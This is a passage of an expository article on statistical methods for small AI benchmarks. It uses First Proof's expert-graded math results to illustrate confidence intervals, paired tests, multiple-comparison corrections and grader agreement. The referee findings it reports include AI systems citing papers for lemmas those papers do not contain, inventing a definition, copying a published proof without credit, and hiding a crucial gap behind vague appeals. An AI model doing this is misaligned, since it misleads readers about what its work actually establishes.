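Humanize's score of zero out of ten is compatible with a system that can solve a quarter of such problems, since that system would fail ten out of ten random problems about 6% of the time. If the evaluator only wants an upper limit on the true success rate θ, she can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side and solve (1 − θ)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives 26%. The two-sided methods give upper limits of 28% to 31%. For larger sets, the one-sided limit after zero successes in n problems is about 3/n.

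A score of zero is stronger evidence of a low solve rate when the set is larger. On the 68 Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom gave to five systems, four solved none and GPT-6 Astra solved two. If the 68 were a random draw, the Wilson upper limit on the solve rate would be about 5% for each of the four systems, and GPT-6 Astra's interval would be about 1% to 10%. The test would then show that all five rates are low, but not that GPT-6 Astra's is higher than the others.

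### Comparing two systems on the same problems

All five systems took the same ten problems, so an evaluator who wants to know which of two systems is better should make a *paired comparison*, problem by problem, rather than simply check whether their intervals overlap. The evidence comes only from the *discordant problems*, which one system solved and the other did not, because problems that both solved or both failed favour neither system.

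If the two systems were equally good, each discordant problem would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin. The exact McNemar test, also known as the sign test when used this way, asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. If there are m discordant problems and the weaker system won c of them, then

p-value = 2 × (probability of c or fewer heads in m tosses),

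with a maximum of 1. The factor of 2 is there because either system might have come out ahead. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing model scores, uses this exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant problems and an approximation when there are more.

When one system wins every discordant problem, the p-value is 2 × (½)ᵐ:

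| Discordant problems, all won by one system | p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 0.004 |

No result can therefore reach the 5% level with fewer than six discordant problems. In First Proof's second batch, according to the verdicts reprinted in *Continual Graph Memory*, ProofCouncil received passing verdicts on six problems and Momus, a harness from Princeton, on one, which ProofCouncil had also solved. The five discordant problems all favour ProofCouncil, but the p-value is 0.063, just above the 5% level. OpenAI's model and a harness from UCLA received passing verdicts on the same five problems, so they have no discordant problems and the comparison gives no evidence that either is better.

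In the third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but a lead of that size on ten problems does not show that one system is better. Only ProofCouncil solved the problems on flow entropy, Tyurin mirrors and Darcy minimax, and only GPT-6 Astra solved the one on geodesic boundaries. If each system were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these four problems, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would occur 62.5% of the time, which gives a p-value of 0.63. Even if ProofCouncil had solved everything GPT-6 Astra solved and two problems more, the p-value would be 0.5.

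ProofCouncil's lead over Humanize is harder to explain by chance. All nine discordant problems favour ProofCouncil, and nine tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way only once in 256 times.

For some of the other pairs, the published account does not list every problem that each system solved. The scores still give a lower limit for the p-value. A lead of five problems requires at least five discordant problems, meaning problems that only one of the two systems solved. Any further discordant problems must split evenly between the systems, which raises the p-value.

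| Pair | Scores | Split of discordant problems | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil and Humanize | 9 and 0 | 9 to 0 | 0.004 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Humanize | 7 and 0 | 7 to 0 | 0.016 |
| ProofCouncil and Siege | 9 and 3 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| ProofCouncil and MerLean | 9 and 4 | 5 to 0 at best | at least 0.063 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Siege | 7 and 3 | 4 to 0 at best | at least 0.125 |
| MerLean and Humanize | 4 and 0 | 4 to 0 | 0.125 |
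| GPT-6 Astra and MerLean | 7 and 4 | 3 to 0 at best | at least 0.25 |
| Siege and Humanize | 3 and 0 | 3 to 0 | 0.25 |
| ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra | 9 and 7 | 3 to 1 | 0.63 |
| MerLean and Siege | 4 and 3 | 1 to 0 at best | 1 |

MerLean, which uses GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but a gap of this size could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that the harness did harm. First Proof concluded from the third batch that "open-weight systems are far behind". The scores show that Humanize, the open-weight system tested, is behind ProofCouncil, but not that it is behind Siege, which runs a closed model. The organisers also had the referees' assessments, which identified major errors in everything Humanize submitted. But the test included only one open-weight model in one harness, so even a clear score would not have described open-weight systems in general.

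Pairing also helps on larger sets. Miller gives the variance of the difference between two scores as

(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B)/n,

where the variances and the covariance are those of the scores on single questions. If the two systems tend to find the same questions hard, the covariance is positive and the difference is more precise than it would be on two separate sets. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in its fourth batch. If this means giving them different problems, comparisons between the two kinds of system will lose this advantage.

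Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, mostly between systems that tended to fail on the same problems. On small sets, intervals computed from the normal approximation again contained the true difference far less often than their stated confidence level implies. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which estimates the size of the difference. An evaluator can report it alongside the McNemar test, which only checks whether the difference could be zero.

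### Ten comparisons at once

Comparing every pair of five systems takes ten tests. At the 5% level, each test has up to a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good systems. If the tests were independent and each had the full 5% chance, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests in the third batch are not independent, because the pairs share systems, but the risk is still well above 5%.

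The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten pairs, a p-value must then be below 0.005. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never stricter. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by 10, the next by 9 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. In the third batch, the smallest p-value, 0.0039 for ProofCouncil and Humanize, becomes 0.039 and passes. The next, 0.016 for GPT-6 Astra and Humanize, becomes 0.14 and fails, so only one of the ten pairs remains clearly different.

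With ten problems, a result can barely pass this test, because a p-value below 0.005 requires one system to win at least nine problems and lose none. An evaluator can avoid most of the penalty for multiple comparisons by choosing one or two comparisons before she sees the scores, such as the best closed system of the previous batch against the best open-weight entrant, and correcting only for those. Picking the largest gap afterwards amounts to testing all ten pairs of systems.

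Large benchmarks have the same problem when the gaps between models are small. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant, though each would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and so had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired comparison might have found some of the three gaps significant.

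### Whether the systems improved between batches

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, a claim that can now be formally tested. OpenAI's model solved five in June, but ProofCouncil's June score is uncertain. An increase of two implies a June score of seven, but the verdicts in *Continual Graph Memory* show six passes. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best June result at "six or seven". Abouzaid and colleagues note that a technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one of June's problems, which may explain the discrepancy.

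The June and October problems were different, so the results can't be compared in pairs. The standard exact method for two separate sets is Fisher's test. If ProofCouncil solved seven of ten problems in June and nine of ten in October, it had three failures in June and one in October. Fisher's test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if the four failures fell on the 20 problems at random. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four problems out of 20, 2,820 are at least that uneven, so the p-value is 0.58. If ProofCouncil solved six problems in June instead of seven, the p-value is 0.30. For OpenAI's rise from five to seven, it is 0.65. None of these differences is close to significant.

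A high p-value does not show that the systems perform equally well. Bowyer and colleagues call Fisher's test overly conservative on small sets, and mention an interval that Newcombe published in 1998 for the difference between two separate scores. For a rise from seven to nine out of ten, that interval shows the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 51.

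The Bayesian method can estimate the probability that the success rate rose between June and October. It assigns a Beta posterior to each batch and calculates how often a random draw from October's exceeds one from June's. This probability is 84% for ProofCouncil, taking seven as its June score, and 81% for OpenAI's model. The figures suggest improvement, which was expected because the underlying models had been replaced, but they leave roughly one chance in five or six that the rate did not rise.

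Two systems improved by the same amount, but their results are not independent evidence, because both took the same ten problems in each batch. If October's problems happened to suit AI systems better, both scores would rise together. ProofCouncil also uses OpenAI's models, which makes its score even less independent. All of these calculations treat the two batches as draws from one population, which they were not.

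To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 70% to 90%, the organisers would need about 59 problems in each batch, almost six times as many as they used.

### How many problems are enough

A designer who wants to measure one system's rate to within a margin of m on either side can turn the standard-error formula around:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

The answer is largest when the true rate is 50%, so she can use that value if she has no idea what to expect. If she is confident that the rate will be near 90%, about a third as many problems will do. To compare two systems, she needs a different formula, which Miller derives. In its simplest form it is

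n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω²/δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference she wants to detect, ω² is the variance of the difference on a single question, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting it. When each answer is simply right or wrong, ω² equals D − δ², where D is the share of problems on which the two systems differ. The last column of the table assumes that they differ on one problem in five.

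| Margin or difference | Problems to measure a rate near 50% | Problems to measure a rate near 90% | Problems to detect a difference between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 35 | 149 |
| 5 points | 384 | 138 | 620 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | 384 | 1,736 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 3,457 | 15,690 |

Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models with partial-credit scores. Miller sets ω² at 1/9, gets about 969 questions and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 is a slip, because two scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, the conditions Miller states, give an ω² of 1/12 and so about 727 questions. The advice is still reasonable, since tests with right-or-wrong answers usually require more than 727 questions.

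Most of these numbers are too large for an expert-graded test. Measuring one system's rate to within 5 points would take more than 38 batches the size of First Proof's. A designer more often has a fixed number of problems and wants to know what they can show, so the next table gives Wilson's 95% interval for three possible scores.

| Problems | Half solved | 90% solved | None solved |
|---|---|---|---|
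| 10 | 24–76% | 60–98% | 0–28% |
| 30 | 33–67% | 74–97% | 0–11% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 83–94% | 0–4% |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 88–92% | 0–0.4% |

Ten problems can distinguish a system that solves most of them from one that solves hardly any. Thirty can show that a system that fails them all has a true success rate of at most about one in nine. With a hundred, the confidence interval is narrow enough to distinguish a system that solves half the problems from one that solves two-thirds, but not from one that solves 55%.

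The McNemar test gives similar results for comparisons between two systems. Suppose that one system's true rate is 90% and the other's is 20%, and that the problems one solves are unrelated to those the other solves. With ten problems, the chance of a significant result is 78%. If the weaker system's true rate is 50%, that chance falls to 19%, even though a gap of 40 points would matter to almost any user. Using thirty problems raises it to 90%. If the rates are 90% and 80%, the chance is below 50% even with a hundred problems.

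An evaluator with ten or thirty problems can establish large differences between systems if she compares only a few systems, but a lead of one or two problems is almost no evidence of which is better.

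## Errors from related problems, repeated runs and disagreeing graders

The intervals computed so far for scores such as 9 out of 10 assume that the problems are unrelated and that the graders make no mistakes. When problems resemble each other or experts disagree, a score has more error than those intervals show. The intervals also don't show how much of the error running the system again would remove.

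### Twelve questions worth three

In the 2023 test of GPT-4, the twelve questions about the order of three cities all called for much the same skill. A system will get most of them right if it can work out positions on a map, and do little better than chance if it can't. After reading a few of the answers, an examiner learns little more about spatial reasoning in general from the rest.

Let σ² be the variance of the result on one question, and let ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, be the correlation between the results on two questions of the same type. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For m questions of one type, that means m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

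(mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²)/m² = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the questions were unrelated, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. The other factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, and dividing m by it gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative. Nobody has measured ρ for the city questions, but if it were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. The twelve questions would then be as informative as 12/4.3, or about three, unrelated ones, and the standard error would be about twice what the usual formula gives. A hundred such questions would be only as informative as 3.3 unrelated ones, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

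The penalty for related questions depends on what the score is meant to describe. If it is meant to describe only questions about the order of cities, the twelve questions count as twelve separate samples, but if it is meant to describe spatial reasoning, they cover just one of many question types.

A designer can lose information in the same way by splitting research problems into parts. Ten problems with three lemmas each produce 30 marks, but if the correlation ρ between marks within a problem is 0.5, they give only as much information as 15 independent marks. First Proof's second batch avoided this by using ten problems from ten groups of contributors, each in a different field.

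### A hundred problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns 100 of GSM8K's word problems into 250 templates, each of which yields many variants with different details. Qiu had a small language model attempt 20 variants of every template 64 times, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results, changing only the number of templates and keeping the mix of difficulty the same.

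| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage after resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula doesn't account for templates. With only ten templates, the interval failed to include the model's score on the full pool about half the time. Two equally good models tested on separate sets of this kind could easily score ten points apart.

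Templates explained about three-quarters of the variation in how often the model solved a variant, so adding variants to each template does little to reduce the standard deviation. Going from five to ten lowers it by about 2%.

The last column shows a common remedy, which resamples whole templates rather than single problems to see how much the score varies. It works well with 50 templates but less well with ten, which are too few to show how much templates differ. Qiu instead estimated ρ from a pilot on 15 of the original word problems not used in the test. The pilot gave a ρ of 0.74, so ten variants per template should multiply the standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8. The ordinary standard error of 3.4 points becomes 9.4, close to the measured 9.2, and coverage rises to 93% or more. The correction worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with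 coverage of only 76% for ten templates.

### Planning from earlier systems' results

An evaluator can skip the pilot if results from other systems on the same test are already available. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and Qiu collected the results of 129 systems on it. Tasks from one repository are much less alike than variants of one template. For a typical system, differences between repositories account for only 3.4% of the variance.

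Even this small correlation matters when a test has many tasks per repository. The score on 40 random tasks has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, but with 20 tasks from each of two repositories it is 9.0, so those 40 tasks are about as precise as 26 random ones. Qiu used ten randomly chosen systems to predict that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 1.27 for the other 119, and the typical measured factor was 1.25. Results from three earlier systems predicted the increase almost as well.

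These predictions also accounted for the share of each small pool that the test sampled, because results vary less when a test draws two of seven eligible repositories than when it draws two of thousands. Without this correction, the predictions were off by 13% to 35%.

Few expert-graded tests have enough data for this method. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources and several problems from each, which is more than most such tests contain in total. ρ depends on both the system and the benchmark, and it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 on SWE-bench Verified. A designer without data can still try several values of ρ. For example, 30 problems in ten groups of three give about as much information as 25 independent problems if ρ is 0.1, 19 if it is 0.3 and 15 if it is 0.5. If 15 is too few for her purpose, she needs more groups.

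### What reruns remove

A model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of problems. If a system solves problem i with probability pᵢ, and the evaluator runs each of n randomly drawn problems K times, then

variance of the score = (variance of the pᵢ)/n + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/(nK).

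K appears only in the second term, so reruns can't reduce the first.

For example, a system might have a 0.9 probability of solving each problem in one half of a list and a 0.3 probability of solving each problem in the other half. Its true rate is 60%, the variance of the pᵢ is 0.09, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.15.

| Problems | Runs of each | Answers to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
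| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.5 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 11.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.2 points |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 9.5 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.0 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |

Running ten problems five times each gives the same precision as running twenty problems once, but experts have to grade 50 answers instead of 20. For a fixed number of answers, adding problems always improves precision more than adding runs. Reruns make sense when good problems are scarcer than grading time, or when the evaluator only cares about those ten problems, so differences between problems no longer add sampling error.

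Reruns help much more in a comparison of two systems on the same problems. If a second system solves the two halves of the list with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it trails the first by ten points on every problem. All the uncertainty in the measured gap then comes from the runs, not from the choice of problems. Even so, the evaluator would need about 25 runs of each system on ten problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. That makes 500 answers, too many for experts to mark easily, though a program could.

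Real systems behave somewhat like this, because they tend to fail the same questions. Wang compared pairs of models on many automated benchmarks and found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise. On HumanEval, a typical case with 164 programming questions, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant, given one run each and no pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

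Evaluators who ignore prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers from run to run, can mistake a lucky result for an improvement. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites Hochlehnert and colleagues' finding that reported improvements on small benchmarks can fall within this variation. It also cites work reporting that models vary even under settings meant to make them deterministic. Another mistake is to measure only prediction noise and present it as the full error. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test with fewer than 100 tasks, for confidence intervals that describe how a score would vary on the same tasks but ignore the choice of tasks.

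First Proof runs each system once per problem, so nobody can estimate the prediction noise from its scores. ProofCouncil lost one of its answers to a technical fault in June, which gives some idea of how much one run can matter. Abouzaid and colleagues rated two other systems' answers to that problem essentially flawless. Both systems used the same main model as ProofCouncil, and the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have done as well. A second run would probably have raised its score by one problem out of ten.

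### How far experts agree

Graders are a third source of error. The simplest measure of their consistency is the share of answers on which they agree, but two graders who marked at random would also agree sometimes. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two referees mark 40 answers as pass or fail, agree on 32 of them, and each pass 20. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. With only 40 answers, this estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.85. On a harder test, each referee might pass only five answers while they still agree on 32. Chance agreement would then rise to 78%, because two graders who fail nearly everything will usually agree, and kappa would drop to 0.09 even though the referees disagree no more often than before.

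*Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to more than two graders, and *Krippendorff's alpha* can also give partial credit for neighbouring grades on an ordered scale. Both correct for chance, so both can fall in the same misleading way. In *TS-Skill* (2026), ten experts judged time-series questions written by three language models. The share of questions that at least 80% of the reviewers accepted rose from 87.9% for the weakest model to 97.1% for the strongest, while alpha fell. Small tests should therefore report raw agreement counts alongside any such statistic.

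Agreement between graders varies widely with what they judge. For *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people graded the answers of a chatbot that explains policies to students, on a scale from 0 to 2. All three gave the same grade to 89.7% of 39 answers when judging whether the source documents supported them (alpha 0.89), but to only 55.8% of 43 answers when judging correctness (alpha 0.69). Disagreements about correctness were often between a 1 and a 2. One grader was stricter on correctness and gave the chatbot 57% of the available points, while the other two gave 64% and 65%, a difference that more questions would not have removed.

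Three mental health experts agreed far less when they rated AI responses in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. If r is this share for one grader, the share for the average of k graders is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 52% for three graders. Reaching 80% would take eleven graders. The experts disagreed most about the responses with the highest stakes. On whether the AI stayed within its proper role, a high score from one expert tended to come with low scores from the others, because they held different views of what an AI should do. Averaging more ratings would estimate the typical opinion more precisely, but it would not settle which view is right.

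Mathematicians at least share a standard for what counts as a proof. In First Proof's second batch, two or three referees read each answer, and the disagreements that Abouzaid and colleagues describe were mild. On one answer to the first problem, one referee asked for minor revisions and the other found the proof essentially flawless. But the referees met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts were not fully independent. The design effect applies to graders too. If the errors of three referees have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as two independent referees.

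*Unjamming Deferrals* used the same three graders throughout, so their strictness affected the whole score. First Proof recruits separate referees for each problem, and differences in strictness partly average out over the ten problems. Because the same small group grades every system's answer to a problem, a strict group also affects the systems about equally.

Ignoring raters' individual habits can make a test look more reliable than it is. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated evaluations with and without tracking each rater's habits across items. For DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one measure when the simulation included these habits. Judging correctness in mathematics should require far fewer raters, but the habits of a few referees can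 still distort a score.

### Where the pass mark falls

A pass mark reduces a range of opinions to pass or fail, and moving it can change a score more than replacing a referee can. In June, First Proof's editors counted an answer as passing if they judged it essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions. The table applies two other pass marks to the same verdicts.

| System | Only essentially flawless | Minor revisions also pass (the actual rule) | Major revisions also pass |
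|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| OpenAI's model | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| UCLA's harness | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Problems solved by at least one system | 3 | 7 | 9 |

Twelve of the 17 passing answers needed minor revisions, so the headline count of seven solved problems depends heavily on that category. Abouzaid and colleagues told unsure referees to treat a mathematical error or gap as a minor revision if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. They also told referees to grade a correct and comprehensible proof no lower than minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations.

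In October, an answer passed if its correctness scores averaged at least 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. First Proof scored attribution separately. GPT-6 Astra passed seven problems, but First Proof reports that only four of the model's ten solutions had adequate citations, so it could have passed at most four if the rule had also required them.

Averaging can let a single referee overrule two others. Scores of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, so the answer fails, although it would pass on a majority vote. This is reasonable for proofs, because one referee may find a fatal gap that the other two missed. Referees can often settle such a split by checking the disputed step together, which is better than averaging or voting.

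The number of referees matters most for answers close to the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and qualified referees would give an answer 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between them. The average of two referees would fall below the pass mark about 24% of the time, and the average of three about 19%. An answer that would average 0.1 would pass less than 1% of the time even with two referees.

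The negative scores deter wrong answers only when systems are judged by their average score. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a declined problem 0, a system gains on average by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. But people usually quote the number of correct answers, which is the same whether a system declines a problem or gets it wrong. Anthropic's Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five. If it had answered the five it declined and got them all wrong, it would still have had three correct answers, but its total score could have been five points lower.

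### Another grader or another problem

More graders reduce the error from grading, but only more problems reduce the error from the choice of problems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) makes the same distinction between disagreement among annotators and differences in difficulty. For a score that averages partial credit from 0 to 1, with G independent graders per answer,

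variance of the score = (variance from problems and runs)/n + (variance from graders)/(nG).

If the variance is 0.16 from problems and runs and 0.04 from graders, individual grades typically differ by 0.2 from what the average expert would give. Ten problems with one grader each then have a standard error of 14.1 points. Adding a second grader for every answer lowers it to 13.4 but requires ten more grades. Adding an eleventh problem with one grader instead lowers it to 13.5 and requires only one more. Even with perfect grading, ten problems would have a standard error of 12.6 points, slightly more than thirteen problems with one grader each.

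A new problem is therefore usually the better choice, provided it doesn't cost too much to write. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt for comparisons with two possible outcomes. Under certain assumptions, a large enough budget favours labelling more items over labelling the same ones again. If a new problem costs c times as much as one grade, the best number of graders per answer is

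√(c × (variance from graders)/(variance from problems and runs)).

With the variances above, two graders are best when a problem costs 16 times as much as a grade, and three when it costs 36 times as much.

However, this calculation assumes that grading errors cancel out, which they don't on a test that a system mostly fails. If a system's true success rate is 5% and a single grader misjudges one answer in ten, the grader will wrongly pass many more answers than she wrongly fails. The expected score is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%, however many problems there are. A majority of three independent graders would misjudge only 2.8% of answers, which brings the expected score down to 7.5%. Extra graders are also worth paying for when the claim concerns one problem, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, since results on other problems can't show whether that proof is right.

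The designer can get the same majority verdicts with fewer reports by giving each answer two graders and adding a third only if the first two disagree about whether it passes. At the error rate above, the first two would disagree on 18% of answers, so each answer would need 2.18 graders on average instead of three.

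## What experts learn by reading every answer

A referee's report explains what is right or wrong with an answer, while a score reduces the report to a pass, a fail or a number. On a test of only ten problems, the explanations can be more useful than the score. After its second batch in June 2026, First Proof published all 39 answers and the referees' reports on them.

### How First Proof graded the second batch

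According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, mathematicians had discussed the first batch's answers only on a message board, and some answers were nearly impossible to vet. For the second batch, the organisers asked each problem's contributors to suggest experts in the field and recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and worked much as they would for a journal.

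The editors gave each answer a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that the referees did not know which system had written it. Each answer went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. Abouzaid and colleagues asked them to give the most weight to correctness, but also to comment on new ideas, writing and credit to earlier work. Each referee recommended one of four verdicts:

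- *essentially flawless*, if they could object only to the style;
- *minor revisions*, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- *major revisions*, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair;
- *reject*, for a strategy that nobody could clearly salvage.

The editorial board then read the reports and settled on one verdict per answer.

Before the test, the contributors also registered statements on novelty and difficulty, which included outlines of their proofs. They had seen some AI answers in April's trial of the problems but not the benchmark's results, so the results could not have influenced the statements. For five problems, they recorded how long their own work had taken.

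| Problem | Contributors' time | Answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (combinatorial topology) | Three or four hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability theory) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (stochastic equations) | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattice theory) | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

A designer who measured difficulty by hours of human work would have ranked Problem 6 hardest of the five, but two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. Five problems are too few, however, to measure how human effort relates to AI success.

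### Missing steps and unsupported citations

The referees repeatedly found answers that treated routine steps in great detail and skipped the difficult one. On Problem 8, about structures called matroids, the answer from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was clearly written and covered the easy material at length. The crucial step got one vague paragraph, which appealed to standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

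The systems often used citations to cover gaps in their proofs. For Problem 3, on weighted sums of coin tosses, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT each built a proof on two lemmas that do not appear in the published papers they cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas and noted that even a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's is an open conjecture. On Problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper older than the concept.

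The referees reported missing or incorrect references in at least 24 of the 39 answers, including at least 11 of the 17 that passed. A reader who knows only that ProofCouncil solved six problems would not know to check its references before relying on a proof.

In October, the referees tracked this recurring complaint by scoring every answer for attribution. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil had adequate citations in seven of its ten answers, three more than GPT-6 Astra alone. Exposition was another weakness. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for it, although nine of the ten were correct.

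### Problem 2: a proof that follows an uncited paper

A paper Möbius band is a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends joined. The geometer Richard Schwartz proved in a 2025 paper that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide for the band to avoid passing through itself. For Problem 2, Schwartz replaced the smooth paper with flat triangles that stretch along some edges and shrink along others. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit by showing that no smaller ratio works and that ratios arbitrarily close to √3 do.

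Schwartz explained in a registered statement that the published theorem does not apply directly to this version. A system would have to find its own proof, or recognise that the paper was relevant and translate its argument. Schwartz expected to be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble the published one.

Three of the four systems translated the published argument. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places and reused its terms, "T-patterns" and "bends", and its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. UCLA's harness used the same labels and cited two older authors but not Schwartz. ChatGPT cited the paper, but only as background for the second half of the proof, although the first half was the part that depended on it. Momus applied Schwartz's theorem to the new case, which the theorem does not cover, and the referees rejected the answer.

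The other three all received minor revisions, because First Proof's rules did not allow a correct proof to fail for poor citation. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's answer immediately for its copying, yet that answer also contained the most original work of the three. For the second half, it found a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. The pass rate counts this answer and UCLA's as equal, although UCLA's harness laboriously approximated a known smooth band with triangles for the same half.

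One referee was evidently Schwartz, who complained that "mine is not" among the papers cited. An author has a stake in being cited, so that complaint would be weak evidence on its own. But both referees of ProofCouncil's answer objected to the copying, and anyone can check for it by comparing the labels in the published documents.

### Problem 5: a new proof and three failures

Problem 5 concerns a curve that is fixed at both ends. The curve smooths out as heat does, random noise shakes it everywhere, and it receives a sharp push wherever its height is zero. The question is whether such a curve can have more than one *invariant measure*, a long-run statistical equilibrium. The contributors proved that it cannot. They say the push is too irregular for the classical methods, so they used newer ones.

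ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion by a different method. It first bounded the effect of the push with a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, which showed that the push is a small disturbance of a simpler equation. It then needed only a classical argument to finish the proof. The contributors had also used the sewing lemma, but in a different way, and ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless.

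ChatGPT also presented its answer as a complete proof. It relied on a published result that holds for almost every starting curve, but cited it as holding for every one. This leaves a gap because a second equilibrium could consist entirely of the exceptional curves, and the problem is to rule that out. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

The other two systems' answers were explicitly incomplete. UCLA's harness listed conditions that would imply the result but verified none of them, and Momus constructed an equilibrium that was already known. The overall score is one pass in four. Readers of the reports also learn that the pass was new mathematics, that one failure would have misled most readers, and that the other two would not have misled anyone who read them to the end.

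### What a single answer can establish

ProofCouncil's proof shows that, by June 2026, a harness built on public models could solve a research problem by a route that the problem's contributors had not taken. One success is enough to show this, without a random sample, provided that the proof is correct, the solution was not available online and the system worked without help. Three experts checked the proof, the contributors had kept theirs unpublished, and First Proof ran the system itself. In the first batch, it was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the systems, so an equally good answer would have been weaker evidence.

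One failure refutes a claim that a system *always* succeeds. Many reliability claims are weaker, and for those the number of failures matters. A system that gets 99% of problems right has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of ten random problems, so one failure is weak evidence against a claim of 99% accuracy. The chance of it failing two or more is only 0.4%.

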